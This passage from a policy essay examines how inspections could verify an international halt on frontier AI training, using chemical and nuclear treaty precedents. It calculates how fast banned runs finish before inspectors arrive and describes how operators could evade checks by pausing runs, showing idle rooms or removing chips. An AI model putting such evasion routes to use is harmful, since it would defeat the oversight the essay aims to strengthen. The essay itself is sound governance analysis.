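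Monitoring equipment is a simpler case. Under both older regimes, hosts resisted equipment that the rules did not mention or described in different words. A general right to install anything on an approved list would avoid such disputes, provided the host could not veto the list. The scale is manageable, since the IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Negotiators could not sensibly write the final list now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits. The highest level, which includes destructive tests on hardware samples and monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

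Thresholds should be the easiest part to change. The IAEA could set its own quantities, whereas the CWC's parties spent years arguing over theirs. AI progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The technical body would need the power to lower a limit within days of such a discovery.

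### How quickly inspectors would have to arrive

The draft's figures allow a rough test of the CWC's deadlines. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days, or about 630,000 seconds, to perform 10²² FLOP. Each chip therefore performs about

10²² ÷ (16 × 630,000) ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP on N chips then takes about 10⁹ ÷ N seconds, or 11.6 days on 1,000 chips and 28 hours on 10,000.

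Under the CWC's minimum notice, up to 120 hours (12 plus 108) can pass before inspectors enter an undeclared site. An operator with 10,000 chips could complete four banned runs in that time. Even if the host received notice just as a run began, any cluster larger than about 2,300 chips would finish the run before inspectors entered. The draft's 24-hour deadline raises that threshold to about 11,600 chips.

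Other governments would need time to notice the run and agree on an inspection. The table shows how long they could take before giving notice and still get inspectors inside during the run.

| Chips | Length of the run | Time to give notice if access takes 120 hours | Time to give notice if access takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 111 days | 115 days |
| 1,000 | 11.6 days | 6.6 days | 10.6 days |
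| 10,000 | 28 hours | None | Under 4 hours |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | None | None |

Under the draft, the 24 hours begin only when the Executive Council calls for the inspection. If a government first used the draft's procedure for clarifying a concern, the suspect would have five days to reply, again long enough for a banned run on about 2,300 chips.

Even if inspectors arrived before a training run ended, they might not stop it, because the operator could save the partly trained model, show them an idle room, and resume the work later or elsewhere. A shorter notice period would therefore not be enough. To stop a run at a large declared site, inspectors or their devices would have to be there before it started, with authority to have the chips switched off.

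Proving afterwards that a run took place depends less on speed than on reliable records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It would record the time of all traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. A violator could still finish a run before anyone intervened, but would then have to explain the recorded traffic.

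An undeclared site would have no such equipment, but inspectors would not need to prove what its chips had computed, because an undeclared cluster above the 16-chip limit is itself a violation. However, the host might remove the chips before inspectors get in. A thousand H100s fit into 125 eight-chip servers, which a host could plausibly truck away in five days. A short deadline for access and early checks on departing vehicles would therefore be most useful at undeclared sites, and continuous monitoring would be most useful at declared ones.

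### What governments can do before a halt

Trial inspections would need no treaty. British officials practised managed access at nuclear weapon sites, but nobody has comparable experience with foreign inspectors in a frontier data centre. A useful trial would test whether inspectors could count the chips and trace their connections without learning a company's secrets. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat verification methods, so the trial should also include a group that tries to disguise a training run as ordinary use. The hosts and the inspectors should come from different countries, as they did in Poland's trial at Soviet bases.

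Export controls offer another way to practise inspections. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and needs to know whether buyers have moved them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks such as inspecting data centres by video and using response times to locate chips, and suggests that using them now would test them for later AI agreements. But the United States would be inspecting its customers, so it would not learn what it is like to be inspected. Its reluctance to be inspected helped to weaken the chemical weapons rules in 1991 and 1998.

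Standing arrangements for inspectors' entry should be cheaper and less controversial. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. That helps only if they have visas and permission to land, which many CWC parties have still not arranged. Negotiators could require each government to submit its entry points, visa arrangements, flight clearances and radio frequencies with its ratification. The treaty could then not enter into force for a state that left them out.

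Scher and colleagues also want governments to locate clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before a halt begins. Companies could install tamper-proof cameras and limits on network speed in advance, so that on the first day inspectors would only have to check them.

Governments that had agreed on a text could then apply it provisionally, meaning they would follow all or part of it before it entered into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. For a halt, the United States and China could begin exchanging chip registers and admitting inspectors while their legislatures were still considering ratification. This would reduce the danger in the period between agreement and entry into force, which for the CWC lasted more than four years.

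However, a state can easily end provisional application, normally by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Inspectors in Iran twice lost their extra access under the Additional Protocol for much the same reason. Some countries' constitutions also limit what a government may apply before parliament has approved it. Provisional application therefore suits reversible steps such as exchanging registers. It would be much riskier for a government to dismantle its own chips while the treaty applied only provisionally.

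Washington and Beijing are far from agreeing on inspection rights. The dialogue they announced in September 2026 has no means of verification or enforcement, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. Even for that, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, said Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

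By mid-November the incident channel was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same report describes a declaration by the United States and nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, including joint action against chip smuggling. The accord could help build the chip registry that Belfield wants. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, both essential to chip production, did not sign it, and China objected to exclusive groupings when asked about it. Allies could use such a group to practise inspections, but a treaty that includes China would need a different forum.

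### Objections to settling access first

Critics can fairly object that negotiating inspection rights takes too long. The chemical weapons negotiators needed at least eight years to write theirs. If the computing needed for a given result kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 6,600-fold in eight years, and 16 H100s could then match the result of today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three hours. Nobody can be confident that the trend will last eight years, but even a halt negotiated in four might come too late.

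The nuclear record is more encouraging. The committees that wrote the model safeguards agreement and the model protocol each finished in about ten months, although the second could draw on years of earlier argument. Negotiators would also have less to write if they settled only the access rights and left the devices and file formats for later. They could draft those rights before governments were ready to sign anything, as the chemical negotiators did with their rolling text. Political will may appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. A government that began drafting only after such a shock would probably copy whatever text was available, including its mistakes.

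Another worry is that detailed rules will become obsolete. This is a good reason to keep chip models and software out of the articles, but not to write the access rights vaguely. Governments argued that chemical sampling was optional even where the annex plainly required it. They could much more easily narrow a right that mentioned only "appropriate access to computing records". The treaty can state precisely what inspectors must be able to establish, such as how much computing a site did in the previous month, without naming a technology.

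The most difficult objection is that governments could use the procedure for adjusting rules to weaken them, or could block a necessary change. Under the draft, either the United States or China could undo an emergency change after 30 days by withholding its vote. Companies would have strong reasons to lobby for looser limits. Finke expects them to work hard to meet the conditions for ending restrictions, whether or not this serves the purpose of those conditions, while other groups might try to keep a halt in place after it was no longer needed.

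Negotiators could reduce this danger by making it easier to tighten the rules than to loosen them. A lower limit set by the technical body would stay in force unless both powers voted against it, while a higher one would need the consent of both. The body could also be allowed to shorten a host's deadlines for granting access, but not to extend them. To stop officials from gaining too much power, the treaty could limit how far they may move a threshold in one year. Washington and Beijing might still refuse to give up their vetoes, and a halt that neither will join is worse than one with a flawed procedure. In that case, the veto should at least not apply to individual inspections, where a single vote could protect a violator.

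A government that disliked a stricter rule could also withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that parties can respond if an outside state starts to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, during which the departing state would have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The shorter period might make governments more willing to join, but a banned training run on 1,000 chips would take only a tenth of that time. Whichever period negotiators chose, inspectors and monitoring devices would have to stay in place until its last day.
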